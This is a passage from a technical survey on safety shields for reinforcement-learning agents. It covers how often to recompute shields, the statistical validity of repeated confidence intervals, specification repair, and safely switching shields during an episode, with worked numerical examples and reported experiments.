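D is the diameter of the MDP, the average number of steps the quickest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this takes longest. Doubling suits this purpose because it keeps policy changes rare, and each change can add up to D to the bound. Waiting for the count to double also loses little precision. A Hoeffding margin shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the count, so until then the old margin is at most about 1.4 times as wide as a current one.

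Neither argument covers safety. If D is finite, the agent can reach any state from any other, so it can recover from every mistake. An irreversible crash makes D infinite, and the bound then guarantees nothing.

The rule can also react far too slowly to a new danger. Suppose an action has caused a crash ten times in 10,000 tries, and then the floor wears smooth and the crash probability rises to 20%. If no other count doubles in the meantime, the next recomputation comes after another 10,000 tries and about 2,000 crashes.

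For environments that change, Jaksch and colleagues restart the algorithm without its old data. If the environment changes ℓ − 1 times, the restarts come at steps i³/ℓ² (rounded up) for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. With nine changes in a million steps, this gives about 460 restarts, and the last ones are some 6,400 steps apart. The designers must know the number of changes in advance. Each restart would also leave a robust shield with no data, as it was at the start.

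### Updating when something happens

Most new observations leave the permitted actions as they were. A triggered system tries to recompute the shield only when they may have changed.

The clearest trigger is a transition that the model had ruled out. In the toy model, a single slip from C to X is enough to show that "hold" is unsafe. Some unexpected transitions don't change the shield, however. If "go" in B sometimes led to A instead of C, the shield would stay the same, because A is also in the winning region. The system can check whether the new state is in the winning region with one lookup.

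A probabilistic shield can be recomputed when a bound on an action's risk crosses the tolerated level. In the earlier example with a 2% crash rate, the upper bound for "go" in C falls to the limit of 0.05 after about 2,435 tries. A system that compared the bound with the limit after every try would need only one recomputation. A rule that recomputed the shield each time the count doubled, at 2,048 and then 4,096 tries, would keep "go" blocked for another 1,661 tries. The agent tries a blocked "go" on only 2.5% of its steps in C, so the delay would last about 66,000 steps there.

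Usually, an action's risk depends on many transitions, and no single bound decides whether the shield permits it. A cautious test is still possible without solving the model. Suppose that since the last recomputation, at most Δ of any action's probability has moved from some successors to others. Each step then adds at most Δ to the risk, so no h-step risk has risen by more than hΔ. If the riskiest permitted action has a risk of 0.04, the limit is 0.05 and the horizon is 100 steps, the shield is guaranteed to remain valid as long as Δ is at most 0.0001. Early in training, estimates constantly change by more than that, so this test would save work mainly later.

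Triggers can also go off too often. In the earlier example with a tolerated risk of 0.27, a system that reacted every time the bound crossed that level would block the action after one try and permit it again after the next. To avoid this, a system can block the action as soon as the bound exceeds 0.27 but permit it again only when the bound has fallen to, say, 0.25.

It is harder to tell a real change from bad luck. If an action has consistently crashed in 2% of tries, one crash in the next 50 tries is expected, but five or more would happen by chance only about 0.3% of the time. If the system runs the same check on 1,600 such state-action pairs, it will raise about five false alarms per round on average. Requiring seven crashes reduces this to about one false alarm in ten rounds, but the system then has to wait for two more crashes when the danger is real. Since a false alarm only uses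 some computation and perhaps imposes a temporary restriction, the lower threshold may still be the better choice.

Recomputing the shield after a real change does little good if the old data still dominate the estimate. In the example of the worn floor, 20 crashes in the first 100 tries after the change would raise the overall crash rate only from 0.1% to 0.3%. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* that Hoeffding intervals can't follow such a change, because Hoeffding's inequality assumes that all the samples come from one fixed distribution. They instead use LUI intervals, which Brorholt and colleagues later adopted. LUI intervals can widen again when the observed frequencies fall outside the current bounds, a situation Suilen and colleagues call a prior-data conflict. A shielding system could also use such a conflict as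 a trigger for recomputing the shield, since the estimator already checks for it.

### Repairing a broken assumption

When a model consists of explicit rules about the environment instead of counts, an observation that breaks a rule triggers recomputation. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that then rewrites the rules and computes a new shield from them. GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1, is a logical format for requirements such as "if the environment meets these assumptions, the system meets these guarantees". Computing a controller for such a requirement takes polynomial time.

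One of their examples is a pump in a mine. When the water is high, the pump must run at the next step, and when there is methane, it must stay off at the next step to avoid an explosion. The designers assume that high water and methane never occur together. If both occur at once, the two guarantees conflict and the original shield has no valid action.

The system checks the assumptions at every step. When it finds a violation, it pauses the agent and proceeds as follows:

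1. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened. In the mine, it drops the rule that high water and methane never coincide.
2. A synthesis program checks whether the system can still meet all its guarantees. If it can, the program computes the new shield.
3. If it can't, the program produces a counter-strategy, a way for the environment to force a violation. The learning program uses this to weaken the guarantees, over several rounds if necessary. In the mine, the pump now has to run only when the water is high and there is no methane.
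4. The synthesis program computes a shield from the repaired rules.

Georgescu and colleagues trained agents in environments that satisfied the original assumptions and tested them in environments that violated those assumptions. Their other task was the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. During the test, oxygen use rose from one unit per step to two once the supply fell to 48 units. The table shows the test results, averaged over ten training runs for the mine and five for Seaquest. A mine episode counts as safe if it meets the repaired guarantees, and a Seaquest episode counts as safe if the oxygen never runs out.

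| Task | Method | Reward | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | No shield | −672 | 0% |
| Mine | Original shield | −747 | 0% |
| Mine | Shield repaired during the test | −765 | 100% |
| Mine | Fixed controller with repaired rules, no learning | −1,018 | 100% |
| Seaquest | No shield | 0 | 0% |
| Seaquest | Original shield | 0 | 0% |
| Seaquest | Shield repaired during the test | 58.8 | 100% |
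| Seaquest | Shield repaired in advance | 75.6 | 100% |

(In the mine, the original shield let the agent do as it liked whenever the two guarantees conflicted.)

The repaired shields kept every test episode safe, and in the mine they earned only a little less reward than the original shield. The Seaquest test was fairly easy, however. The submarine rises four units of depth per step, so it needs 23 steps to surface from the maximum depth of 92. At the faster rate of oxygen use, this takes 46 units, just under the 48 it has when the rate changes. If the rate had changed when the submarine was at the bottom with 30 units left, which is safe under the original rules, it would have run out of oxygen before surfacing, however the shield was repaired.

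The repair also gives up some goals. In Seaquest, it dropped the requirement to keep rescuing divers at the two deepest of the four levels. In the mine, the system could instead have weakened the rule against pumping when methane is present, which Georgescu and colleagues assume would be more dangerous. The program runs without human help, but someone has to decide beforehand which guarantees matter most.

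Some broken assumptions can't trigger a repair. In a variant of the mine task, the designers assume that the methane will always eventually clear for at least two steps in a row. No finite observation can disprove this, because the methane might still clear later, so all the system can do is issue a warning after a long wait. Repairs also only weaken assumptions, so if a faulty sensor caused the violation, fixing the sensor doesn't restore the discarded assumption.

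### Before the model has caught up

After a trigger shows that the model is wrong, correcting it may take many more observations. In *Fear Field*, Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues (2023) propose a stopgap for this period. Their robot crosses a frozen lake, a grid of 100 squares with 16 holes. A small neural network predicts the outcome of each move, and the shield blocks moves predicted to end in a hole. After 350 episodes, the ice becomes slippery and every action carries the robot one square further than before.

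The first wrong prediction triggers an update, but the system collects 1,000 samples before it retrains the network. An episode has at most 100 steps, so this takes at least ten episodes. During that time, the shield also forbids squares within a margin around each hole. The margin is as wide as the largest recent prediction error, here one square. If a move would make the robot slide one square past its predicted position into a hole, the predicted position is next to the hole, so the shield blocks the move. The margin disappears once 800 predictions in a row have been correct.

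In 50 trials of 700 episodes each, the rate of unsafe states was 0.77% without a shield, 0.0156% with an ordinary shield and 0.0018% with the extra margin. These rates are averages over whole trials, including long periods when the model was accurate, so unsafe states were more frequent just after a change. In 60% of the trials, the robot with the extra margin never fell into a hole. Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues attribute the remaining falls to inaccuracies in the retrained network. The method also can't protect the robot on its first slippery step, because the margin is zero until a prediction has failed.

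The extra caution slowed learning because it often blocked the route the robot already knew, and the robot had to find another. In two trials, the policy never recovered after the ice returned to normal. The network had not updated properly, so the robot kept falling into holes and never collected the data needed to correct it.

### Danger first

How long an update can wait depends mostly on whether new data show an action to be more dangerous or safer than the model assumed. Suppose the agent spends 20 steps of every episode holding in C, and the model wrongly treats "hold" as safe when it crashes with probability 0.02. About a third of the episodes then end in a crash. If the error is discovered just after an update and the next one is 1,000 episodes away, the old shield allows about 330 more crashes. Recomputing the shield immediately avoids them. If the data instead show that "go" in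 C is safe, waiting 1,000 episodes means the agent misses the reward in D for that time but causes no additional crashes.

This suggests combining the rules. The system checks for new dangers at every step and responds at once, but it can wait for a fixed interval or a doubled count before acting on evidence that an action is safer than the shield assumes. It can block a dangerous action immediately, without solving the model, but it still has to repair the shield in other states. If it blocks only "hold" in C after the slip, the shield still permits "go" in B, which leads to a state with no safe action left.

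An update showing that an action is safer than previously estimated can also be urgent, because a delay in allowing that action is harmless only if the agent already has another safe one. If the agent is already in C when the slip is discovered, the shield should be recomputed as soon as possible to allow "go", because every further "hold" may end in a crash. The same applies wherever the shield is using its fallback, since the blocked action may turn out to be the safest one available.

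The aircraft results suggest that reacting quickly to apparent danger can also backfire if the evidence is weak. A single observation of an impossible transition or a broken rule is strong evidence, but a slightly higher crash rate may be chance. Brorholt and colleagues tested only fixed intervals, so it is still unknown whether a combined rule would do better in their environments.

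## Does the error probability hold up when the shield is recomputed many times?

Frequent recomputation requires more computation and can also make it more likely that at least one shield relies on a wrong interval. Suppose a system computes 100 robust shields, each using intervals that contain all the true probabilities with probability 90%. On average, up to ten of these shields rely on a wrong interval. The chance that none do depends on how much data the shields share. If each shield used entirely new data, the chance could be as low as 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If they all used the same data, they would all be right or wrong together, and the chance would stay at 90%.

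A learning system lies between these extremes, because each shield uses all the old data plus some new data. Clinical trials have the same problem when researchers check accumulating results several times. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the chance that at least one check wrongly finds a difference between two equally good treatments when each check has a 5% error probability. This is also the chance that at least one of the corresponding 95% intervals misses the true difference of zero.

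| Number of checks | 1 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one error | 5% | 14% | 19% | 37% | 53% | 100% |

A result like the one in the last column also holds for learned MDPs. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) prove that if a system recomputes a Hoeffding or Clopper–Pearson interval after every try of a transition with probability 1/2, the interval is certain to miss that value eventually, however small the error probability of each interval is. They list the method of Suilen and colleagues among several whose correctness proofs fail because they reuse the full error probability at every update.

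The PAC estimator of Brorholt and colleagues also divides its error probability of 0.1 among the transitions but not among the updates. A run of 10,000 episodes uses ten shields. The first uses no data, so its intervals can't be wrong, but the error probabilities of the other nine add up to 0.9.

The actual risk is often much smaller. Kueffner and colleagues found no case where an implementation with Hoeffding intervals reliably fails, because these intervals are so wide. After 1,000 tries of "go" in the toy model, the margin of 0.047 is more than ten times the standard deviation of the estimate, so even thousands of updates are unlikely to produce an error. For a transition with probability 1/2, the margin is only about three standard deviations. Clopper–Pearson intervals are much less conservative, so using them repeatedly is riskier.

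### Dividing the error probability among the updates

The simplest repair uses the union bound, which says that the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual error probabilities. Update i can therefore use an error probability of δ/(i(i+1)). Since 1/(i(i+1)) = 1/i − 1/(i+1), the total over all updates is

δ · (1 − 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 + 1/3 − …) = δ.

With δ = 0.1, the first update gets 0.05 and the hundredth gets about 0.00001. Hoeffding margins depend only on the logarithm of this number, so for a single transition, the margin at update 100 is

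√( ln(2/0.0000099) / ln(2/0.1) ) ≈ 2.0

times as wide as the uncorrected one. Getting back to the uncorrected width takes about four times as much data. The price is lower in large models. With 10,000 uncertain transitions, each one already has an error probability of only 0.00001 before the correction, which then widens the margin by about a third. If the designers know that there will be exactly 100 updates, they can give each one δ/100, and the margin for a single transition grows by a factor of 1.6 instead of 2.

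Using up the error probability too quickly can stop the intervals from shrinking. Suppose update i gets an error probability of δ/2ⁱ, with 100 new tries between updates. The logarithm in the margin then grows as fast as the data, so the margin never falls below 0.059. Kueffner and colleagues prove that the same problem occurs whenever the error probability shrinks exponentially and the updates are evenly spaced.

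Even with δ/(i(i+1)), an interval widens when an update adds no data for it. Suppose "go" in C has crashed in 110 of 5,500 tries and the agent then stops trying it. With a tolerated risk of 0.05, the robust shield permits "go" at update 15 and blocks it at update 16, although there is no new data from C. Intersecting each interval with the earlier ones prevents this. Intersection works only if the intervals are jointly valid, which is what dividing the error probability provides. If the system intersected ordinary intervals instead, the chance of a permanent error would grow with the number of updates, as in the table.

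### Data collected under earlier shields

Dividing the error probability among updates does not fully justify the error bound, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to a number of tries fixed in advance. By update 10, the number of times the agent has tried an action depends on the earlier shields, which depend on how earlier tries turned out.

The shields influence when the agent stops trying an action, but not the outcome of any single try. In an MDP, the next state depends only on the current state and action, so Suilen and colleagues can treat each try as a separate experiment, however the agent reached that state. But stopping based on earlier outcomes can bias the observed rates. Suppose an action slips half the time, and the shield blocks it after the first slip or after two tries, whichever comes first. The observed slip rate is then 1 with probability 1/2, 0.5 with probability 1/4,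 and 0 with probability 1/4. Its average is 0.625, so the action looks more dangerous than it is.

The opposite error, permitting an unsafe action, is worse. A shield permits an action as soon as the upper bound on its risk falls below the limit, which is most likely just after a lucky series of tries. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) describes choosing the sample size by looking at the data as a well-known form of "p-hacking".

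Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing a set number of simulator samples for every state and action before training and computing only one shield. A system that learns as it acts can instead divide the error probability among all possible numbers of tries. If a transition is assigned an error probability of δ′, its interval after n tries is assigned δ′/(n(n+1)). The intervals then remain valid whatever the earlier shields did. Computing a new interval only when the number of tries has doubled requires less data, because the error probability is divided among far fewer intervals.

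### Intervals that hold at every moment

The union bound is overly conservative because it counts the error risks of the intervals after 1,000 and 1,001 tries separately, although these intervals share almost all their data. A confidence sequence accounts for this overlap. It gives an interval after every try, and with at least the stated probability, all of these intervals contain the true value. It therefore stays valid even if the data determine when to stop or recompute.

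*Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* gives an explicit formula. For a crash probability, it becomes

observed rate ± 0.85 · √( (ln ln(2n) + 0.72 · ln(10.4/δ′)) / n ).

The double logarithm grows slowly, from about 2.0 at 1,000 tries to 2.7 at a million. The table shows how many tries the robust shield needs before it permits "go" in the toy model, again assuming that 2% of tries crash, δ′ is 0.025 and the tolerated risk is 0.05.

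| Method | Tries needed | Valid if the data influence the number of tries? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Hoeffding interval | 2,435 | no |
| Error probability divided among updates, at update 100 | about 7,560 | no |
| Divided among all numbers of tries | about 13,000 | yes |
| Divided among doublings | 8,192 | yes |
| Confidence sequence | about 5,270 | yes |

Another way to build a confidence sequence is to test every possible crash probability and keep those that the data have not ruled out. To test a value of 2%, the system keeps a score that starts at 1. Before each try, it predicts the crash probability from the earlier tries. After the try, it multiplies the score by the probability it had predicted for the outcome, divided by the probability of that outcome if the true value were 2%.

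With a prediction of 10%, a crash multiplies the score by 0.1/0.02 = 5 and a safe outcome multiplies it by 0.9/0.98 ≈ 0.918. If the crash probability really is 2%, the expected factor is 0.02 · 5 + 0.98 · 0.918 = 1, so the score does not rise on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the score ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. For δ = 0.1, the system rejects the value of 2% once the score reaches 10. Two crashes in the first ten tries raise the score to about 12.6 if the prediction stays at 10%, so the system would reject 2%.

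The best method of Kueffner and colleagues applies this test to all successors of an action together. They compared 20 methods for estimating the probability of reaching a goal to a given precision. On average, this method needed 1.3 times as many samples as the best method for each model, while the only earlier method they consider sound needed 50 times as many. They first divide the error probability among the state-action pairs, and each pair's confidence sequence advances only when the agent tries that action. Updates without new data therefore use up none of the error probability, so a system can recompute its shield any number of times.

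### Checking a safe set on fresh data

If the intervals for all transitions are simultaneously correct, everything the system computes from them is valid, including a safe set it picks after looking at the data. But some methods only bound the risk of one particular set, and that bound can fail if the system used the same data to choose the set.

Suppose a robot can choose among 1,000 routes, each with a crash probability of 10%, and tries each route 30 times. About 42 routes will have no crashes. Thirty runs without a crash give a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the crash probability. For a route chosen beforehand, a bound computed this way would be wrong less than 5% of the time. If the robot picks a route because it had no crashes, the bound is certain to be wrong, because new runs on that route would still crash 10% of the time.

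Hashimoto and colleagues encounter this problem in systems that may have infinitely many states. They assume that each transition probability is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, with unknown weights. They look for a set of states in which the agent can remain for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. Regression estimates that probability, and the method subtracts a margin that is larger where there is less data. Each update has three steps:

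1. Using the data from training, start with all states that meet the safety requirement and remove those whose lower bound is less than 1 − ε. Repeat this with the remaining states until none drop out. The result is a tentative safe set.
2. Collect fresh data and use it to apply the same test once to the tentative set.
3. Deploy the set only if every state in it passes. The permitted actions come from the calculation with the fresh data.

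The fresh data didn't influence the choice of set, so the bound applies as if the designers had fixed the set in advance. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that an unsafe tentative set passes with probability at most 1 − η, where η is the chosen confidence level. The fraction of accepted sets that are safe can still be lower than η. If 95 of 100 tentative sets are unsafe and η is 0.9, up to 9.5 unsafe sets may pass on average, along with at most five safe ones.

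The fresh data must come from separate runs under a fixed policy that doesn't depend on the learner's current policy or shield, so the latest shield can't protect the agent during these runs. The initial shield could, because it is fixed in advance, but it may keep the agent out of the new states where data are most needed. For a horizon of N steps, the proof also requires a separate dataset for each of the N stages of the calculation.

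Hashimoto and colleagues state that every update needs either a new batch of data or one reserved for it from the start. Using the same batch to check several sets would require a further statistical argument if earlier checks influenced the later sets. Even with fresh batches, the total error probability can grow with each update, because each check has its own chance of passing an unsafe set. The system could limit the total to δ by giving check i an error probability of δ/(i(i+1)), but each check would then need more data. They leave more precise accounting of the error over repeated updates to future work.

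The rule that a new set must contain the old one is optional. It stops noise in the estimates from shrinking the shield, but it can also keep a mistaken shield in place. If an early check wrongly accepts a set containing a dangerous state, only a set that also contains that state can replace it. Without the rule, the system would switch to the first corrected set that passes the check.

### The MountainCar experiment

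Hashimoto and colleagues tested their shield on MountainCar, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine must swing back and forth in a valley until it is fast enough to climb out. They removed the usual limits on position and speed so that the car could leave the safe range. They trained two kinds of agent, DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) and SARSA (a related method, used here with a simpler linear model), and ran each 30 times with and without the shield. A run counts as safe if the car never left the safe range in 4,000 training steps.

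| Agent | Safe runs: unshielded | Safe runs: shielded | Reached the goal: unshielded | Reached the goal: shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| SARSA | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The shield clearly made training safer, but as in the route example, 30 safe runs out of 30 are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5% per run. The differences in reaching the goal are small enough to be due to chance. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that SARSA did worse because the shield blocks some of the fast movements the car needs.

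The experiment doesn't test the error probability itself, because the safety margin depended on a tuned parameter rather than on η. The simulated car also moves without random disturbances, which makes its behaviour easier to learn.

### Estimators without a stated error probability

The MAP and LUI estimators that Brorholt and colleagues use have no error probability to divide among updates. They converge in the long run, but this doesn't guarantee that they are accurate at any particular update. It also doesn't help with states the agent no longer visits, where even random exploration adds no data.

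The LUI intervals become less reliable as data accumulate. Their width shrinks as 1/N, while the random error in the observed rate shrinks only as 1/√N. Suppose "go" in C crashes with probability 0.02, the prior interval runs from 0 to 1, and the estimator processes all the data in one update. The upper bound is then below the true value in about 1% of cases after 1,000 tries, 25% after 10,000 and 42% after 100,000.

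These errors are small. When the upper bound is too low after 10,000 tries, it is too low by less than 0.001 on average. This hardly matters for an action the agent takes once, but over 100 steps even an error of 0.0005 per step adds up to almost as much uncounted risk as the default shield tolerates in total.

Point estimates can be much further off when there is little data, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found frequent safety violations with such estimates on small and medium-sized samples.

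If all possible successors are known, a system using either estimator can still use the shield from the safety game wherever the winning region isn't empty, because that shield's guarantee doesn't depend on the estimated probabilities.

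## Does safety survive a switch of shields in the middle of an episode?

A correct new shield can still fail to protect an agent mid-episode, because the agent may already be in a state where the new shield permits no action.

In a safety game, the system can safely switch shields at once if the agent's current state lies in the new winning region and the new model includes every successor that can really occur. How the agent reached that state and whether the old shield was correct don't matter.

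### When the new region contains the old one

If the new winning region contains the old one, the system can safely switch shields at any moment, because every state the agent can reach under the old shield is also in the new region. Suppose that in the toy model the agent is holding in C under the original shield when both updates arrive together, so that "hold" may now end in X and "go" leads only to D. The winning region is {A, B, C, D} before and after the updates, so the system can switch immediately. It should do so because the original shield permits only "hold", which may now lead to a crash.

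This reasoning assumes that the agent has obeyed the old shield. Brorholt and colleagues' agent takes random steps that bypass the shield, so it may have left the old region. Such a system has to look up the current state as well as compare the regions.

Feng and colleagues rely on growing regions to change their shield at every control cycle, while the train or aircraft is moving. In place of a winning region, they use an invariant, a formula that describes the states from which the shield can keep the system safe. Tightening the bounds never makes this invariant false. The expert also has to prove that each cycle preserves the invariant and that the controller always has an allowed action wherever the invariant holds. The safety guarantee then covers the whole run, however often the bounds change.

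Updating during a run also restricts their method in two ways. First, the invariant cannot include a bound on the slope at the train's present position, because the train moves on before the cycle ends. It instead uses a bound that loosens in proportion to the train's speed. Second, the system cannot use the same measurement in more than one cycle. A measurement can influence where the train goes next, so the new position carries information about that measurement, and using the position to choose which old measurements to reuse would be an indirect form of cherry-picking.

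### Two regions that are both right

A set of safe states is valid if every state in it has an action whose real successors all lie in the set. If a model includes all the real successors, its winning region is valid. Two such models can contain different errors, for example because they were learned from separate batches of data, so their winning regions may each contain states that the other lacks.

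Suppose a robot can park in bay E or bay F, where its only action is "stay", which in reality always keeps it in place. The old model wrongly lists a crash as possible in E, so the old safe region includes F but not E. The new model makes the same mistake about F instead, so the new safe region includes only E. If the system switches shields while the robot is in F, the new shield permits no action, even though the robot is safe there.

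The system can avoid this by keeping the old shield in reserve, because the union of two valid sets V and V′ is itself valid. Take any state in the union. If it belongs to V, it has an action whose real successors all lie in V, and so in the union. If it belongs to V′, the same argument works with V′. Saoud and Arcak (2023), in *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems*, state this result for control systems with disturbances and conclude that a largest valid set exists. They do not discuss shields, but a switching rule follows directly:

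*Use the new shield in every state of the new region, and the old shield in states that only the old region contains.*

The robot in F therefore stays under the old shield. If it enters the new region, the new shield takes over and keeps it there, so the system can delete the old one. After several updates in one episode, the system may have to store several shields and use the newest one whose region contains the current state.

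Merging the models can permit more than taking the union of their safe regions. If both models include all the real successors, so does a merged model that keeps only the successors they share. Suppose that in a third bay, G, the old model includes a collision with a wall and the new one a collision with a shelf, and neither can happen. Both safe regions exclude G, so their union does too, but the merged model contains neither collision, so G is safe. The system has to solve or repair the merged game to establish this, whereas the union requires only a lookup.

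### When new data refute the old model

The union argument fails if either region is invalid. After the slip in the toy model, the original region {A, B, C, D} is invalid because both actions in C may crash. If the switching rule were applied anyway, an agent in C would stay under the original shield, which permits "hold" even though it may crash.

No other switching rule would help that agent, because the new shield permits no action in C. The guarantee was already void when the agent entered C, before anyone knew about the slip. The agent can now only resort to some form of emergency behaviour. For an agent in A or B, switching immediately is still worthwhile because the new shield keeps it out of C.

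An observation may refute only one part of the old model. The system can then add the observed successor to that model and remove the states that are no longer safe from the old region. If the corrected model includes all the real successors, the remaining region is valid and the switching rule works again. For example, a slip in a distant aisle need not affect the robot parked in F.

### Waiting for a better moment

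The algorithm of Brorholt and colleagues replaces the shield only at the start of an episode. This is safe and simple if the old shield is still valid and the initial state lies in the new region. If the data show that the old shield is invalid, waiting for the next episode can be dangerous. An agent holding in C with 50 steps left and a crash probability of 0.02 per step has a 64% chance of crashing before the episode ends. An agent elsewhere may also enter C during those steps.

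Some tasks, such as controlling traffic lights, have no episodes, and then this wait never ends.

Waiting until the agent enters the new region, as the switching rule does, usually takes less time. But it is safe only while the old shield is valid, and the wait can go on forever. The robot in F, for example, will never leave its bay. Another agent might be able to reach the new region but have no reason to go there, because its policy earns enough reward where it is.

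To check beforehand whether the wait can be made to end, the system can compute the states from which the agent can force a visit to the new region using only actions that the old shield permits. This takes time linear in the size of the game. If the agent is in one of these states, the system can narrow the old shield to actions that bring the agent closer to the new region. From any other state, an adversary could keep the agent out indefinitely, though a random environment may still let it in.

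### Obligations left over from the old shield

If a requirement depends on earlier events, the new shield also has to inherit the current state of the requirement's automaton, in addition to the state of the tank. For example, the water tank's valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. If a new shield takes over one second after the valve has opened and starts its record of past events from scratch, it might let the valve close immediately. Transferring the automaton's state is easy if only the model has changed, because the automaton is still the same.

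*Live Synthesis* (Finkbeiner, Klein and Metzger, 2021) deals with updates that change the requirement itself. In its example, a satellite orbiting Mars sends instructions to base stations on the ground. When one station fails, the satellite needs a new controller that no longer waits for that station's data. If the operators restarted the satellite with such a controller, a working station could wait forever for an instruction that the old controller should have sent but hadn't yet. Under the paper's proposed logic, the old requirement creates no new obligations after the update, but the new controller has to fulfil those still open.

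An update may have to be correct only after one known history, or it may have to be correct at any moment. In both cases, computing the update can take time doubly exponential in the length of the requirements. This is no worse than ordinary synthesis in the same logic, but far slower than solving a safety game.

### Computing the handover itself

Dynamic controller update, a method by Nahabedian and colleagues, computes the handover together with the new controller, so that the wait is certain to end. Zudaire, Nahabedian and Uchitel (2021), in *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs*, summarise the method and extend it to drone missions. It distinguishes four events:

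- *hotSwap*: the new controller replaces the old one.
- *stopOld*: the old requirement stops applying.
- *reconfig*: the new environment model replaces the old one.
- *startNew*: the new requirement starts to apply.

The new controller chooses the moments for *stopOld*, *reconfig* and *startNew*, but *hotSwap* can come at any time. The designers also write a transition requirement, Θ, which restricts what may happen during the handover. An algorithm then looks for a new controller and a function f that assigns it a starting state for every state the old controller might be in. The combined system must never get stuck, the controller must never block an event outside its control, and four conditions must hold:

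1. The old requirement holds until *stopOld*.
2. Θ holds.
3. The new requirement holds from *startNew* onwards.
4. After *hotSwap*, the other three events all happen eventually.

f covers every state of the old controller, so the drone can keep flying during the computation, and the result works wherever the drone is when the computation finishes. Condition 4 rules out an endless wait.

Under the standard Θ, at least one of the two requirements must apply at all times. This can be impossible. In one example, a drone patrols the left column of a small grid, and the right column is a no-fly zone. The new mission swaps the two columns. Every cell violates one of the missions, so the drone can't start the new one before it stops the old one, and the algorithm finds no solution. Zudaire and colleagues therefore weaken Θ. Once the old requirement ends, the drone has to stay in the two bottom cells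 until the new one starts. A solution then exists, because the drone can cross between the columns along the bottom. Neither no-fly rule applies during the crossing, so the designers have to decide whether that is acceptable.

The method can also postpone the change of mission. In another example, a new rule forbids carrying three packages at once, and a delivery drone is already carrying two when the new controller takes over. Picking up the next package immediately would break the rule, so the controller has the drone deliver the two packages under the old mission and collect the next one before it starts the new mission.

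For two valid shields over the same states, Θ could require the agent to stay in the union of their regions. But the method assumes that the old environment model is correct until *reconfig*, so it suits planned changes and can't rescue an agent from C after a slip that the old model had ruled out.

### Risk judged afresh at every step

Most probabilistic shields don't account for the risk the agent has already taken, so they have no whole-episode guarantee for a switch to break.

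Suppose the tolerated risk is 5%, the horizon is ten steps, and the agent takes the full 5% risk once every ten steps. The probability that it completes 100 steps without a crash is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. It therefore has about a 40% chance of crashing within those 100 steps, even though every action was within the limit.

Safety can get worse, because the shield starts a new window at every step. If the shield permits an action with a 5% chance of a crash and the agent takes it 100 times in a row, the agent has a 0.6% chance of surviving.

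After a switch during the episode, the usual guarantee for the next h steps still applies if the new model is right and the current state has an action within the limit. Like the old shield, the new one does not account for earlier risks.

### Shields that bound the total

Heck and colleagues study shields that keep the probability of ever crashing, measured from the start of the episode, at or below a threshold whatever the agent tries to do. Such a shield generally needs memory to permit much. One quantity it can track is the incurred risk, which adds up the following product over all the steps so far:

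(probability of getting this far) × (increase in the lowest achievable crash probability caused by the agent's choice).

In an example based on one of theirs, the lowest achievable crash probability is 0.1 in every state and the threshold is 0.2, so the agent may add at most 0.1 of risk. Its first risky action crashes with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to the next state. Given this choice, the lowest achievable crash probability is 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19, so the incurred risk is 0.09. A second such action would add 0.9 · 0.09 = 0.081, bringing the total to 0.171. The shield blocks the second action because this total exceeds the allowed 0.1.

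The incurred risk covers only the path the agent has taken, so checking it alone does not guarantee that the total risk stays within the threshold. In the earlier task, chance sends the agent to one of two states, each with a safe and a fatal action, and the threshold is 0.5. The fatal action in either state adds 0.5 · 1 = 0.5, which is just allowed. A shield that checks only the incurred risk therefore permits both fatal actions, and an agent that always takes the fatal action is certain to crash. Heck and colleagues call this shield optimistic. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst behaviour on every path not taken. This guarantees that the risk stays within the threshold, but in their experiments the shield permitted no more than one that allows only the safest actions.

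They therefore build each shield by starting with the safest actions and adding one choice at a time, provided that even the most dangerous policy the enlarged shield permits would stay within the threshold. In the two-state task, such a shield can permit the fatal action on one side but not on both.

The switching rule for safety games does not apply to these shields. One shield might permit the fatal action only on the left and another only on the right. Each limits the crash probability to 0.5, but using the first on the left and the second on the right makes a crash certain.

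Heck and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen when a system enlarges its shield at every step, even with a perfect model. Suppose the initial shield permits neither fatal action, and the agent lands on the left and requests the fatal action there. Permitting the fatal action only on the left gives a total crash probability of 0.5, so the system adds it to the shield and the agent crashes. If the agent had landed on the right, the system would have permitted the fatal action there by the same calculation. Every shield is safe, but the agent crashes wherever it lands because the choice of shield depends on the chance outcome.

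Their online shield therefore changes only between episodes. It blocks the fatal action the first time the agent tries to take it on the left, permits it there from the next episode on, and then always blocks it on the right. The agent has to wait an episode for each new permission, but this restricts it little overall. In their larger drone task, with a threshold of 0.2 and an agent that ignores safety, the online shield permitted 73% of the agent's choices, with a crash probability of 19.7%. A shield that allowed only the safest actions permitted 16% of choices.

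### Handing over the remaining budget

If the model changes during an episode, a shield with a total limit also has to account for the risk already spent. The risk budget of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues makes this easy to see. Suppose the budget starts at 0.05 and the agent takes an action that crashes with probability 0.04. A crash counts as a budget of 1, so the budget b that remains if the agent survives has to satisfy

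0.04 · 1 + 0.96 · b = 0.05,

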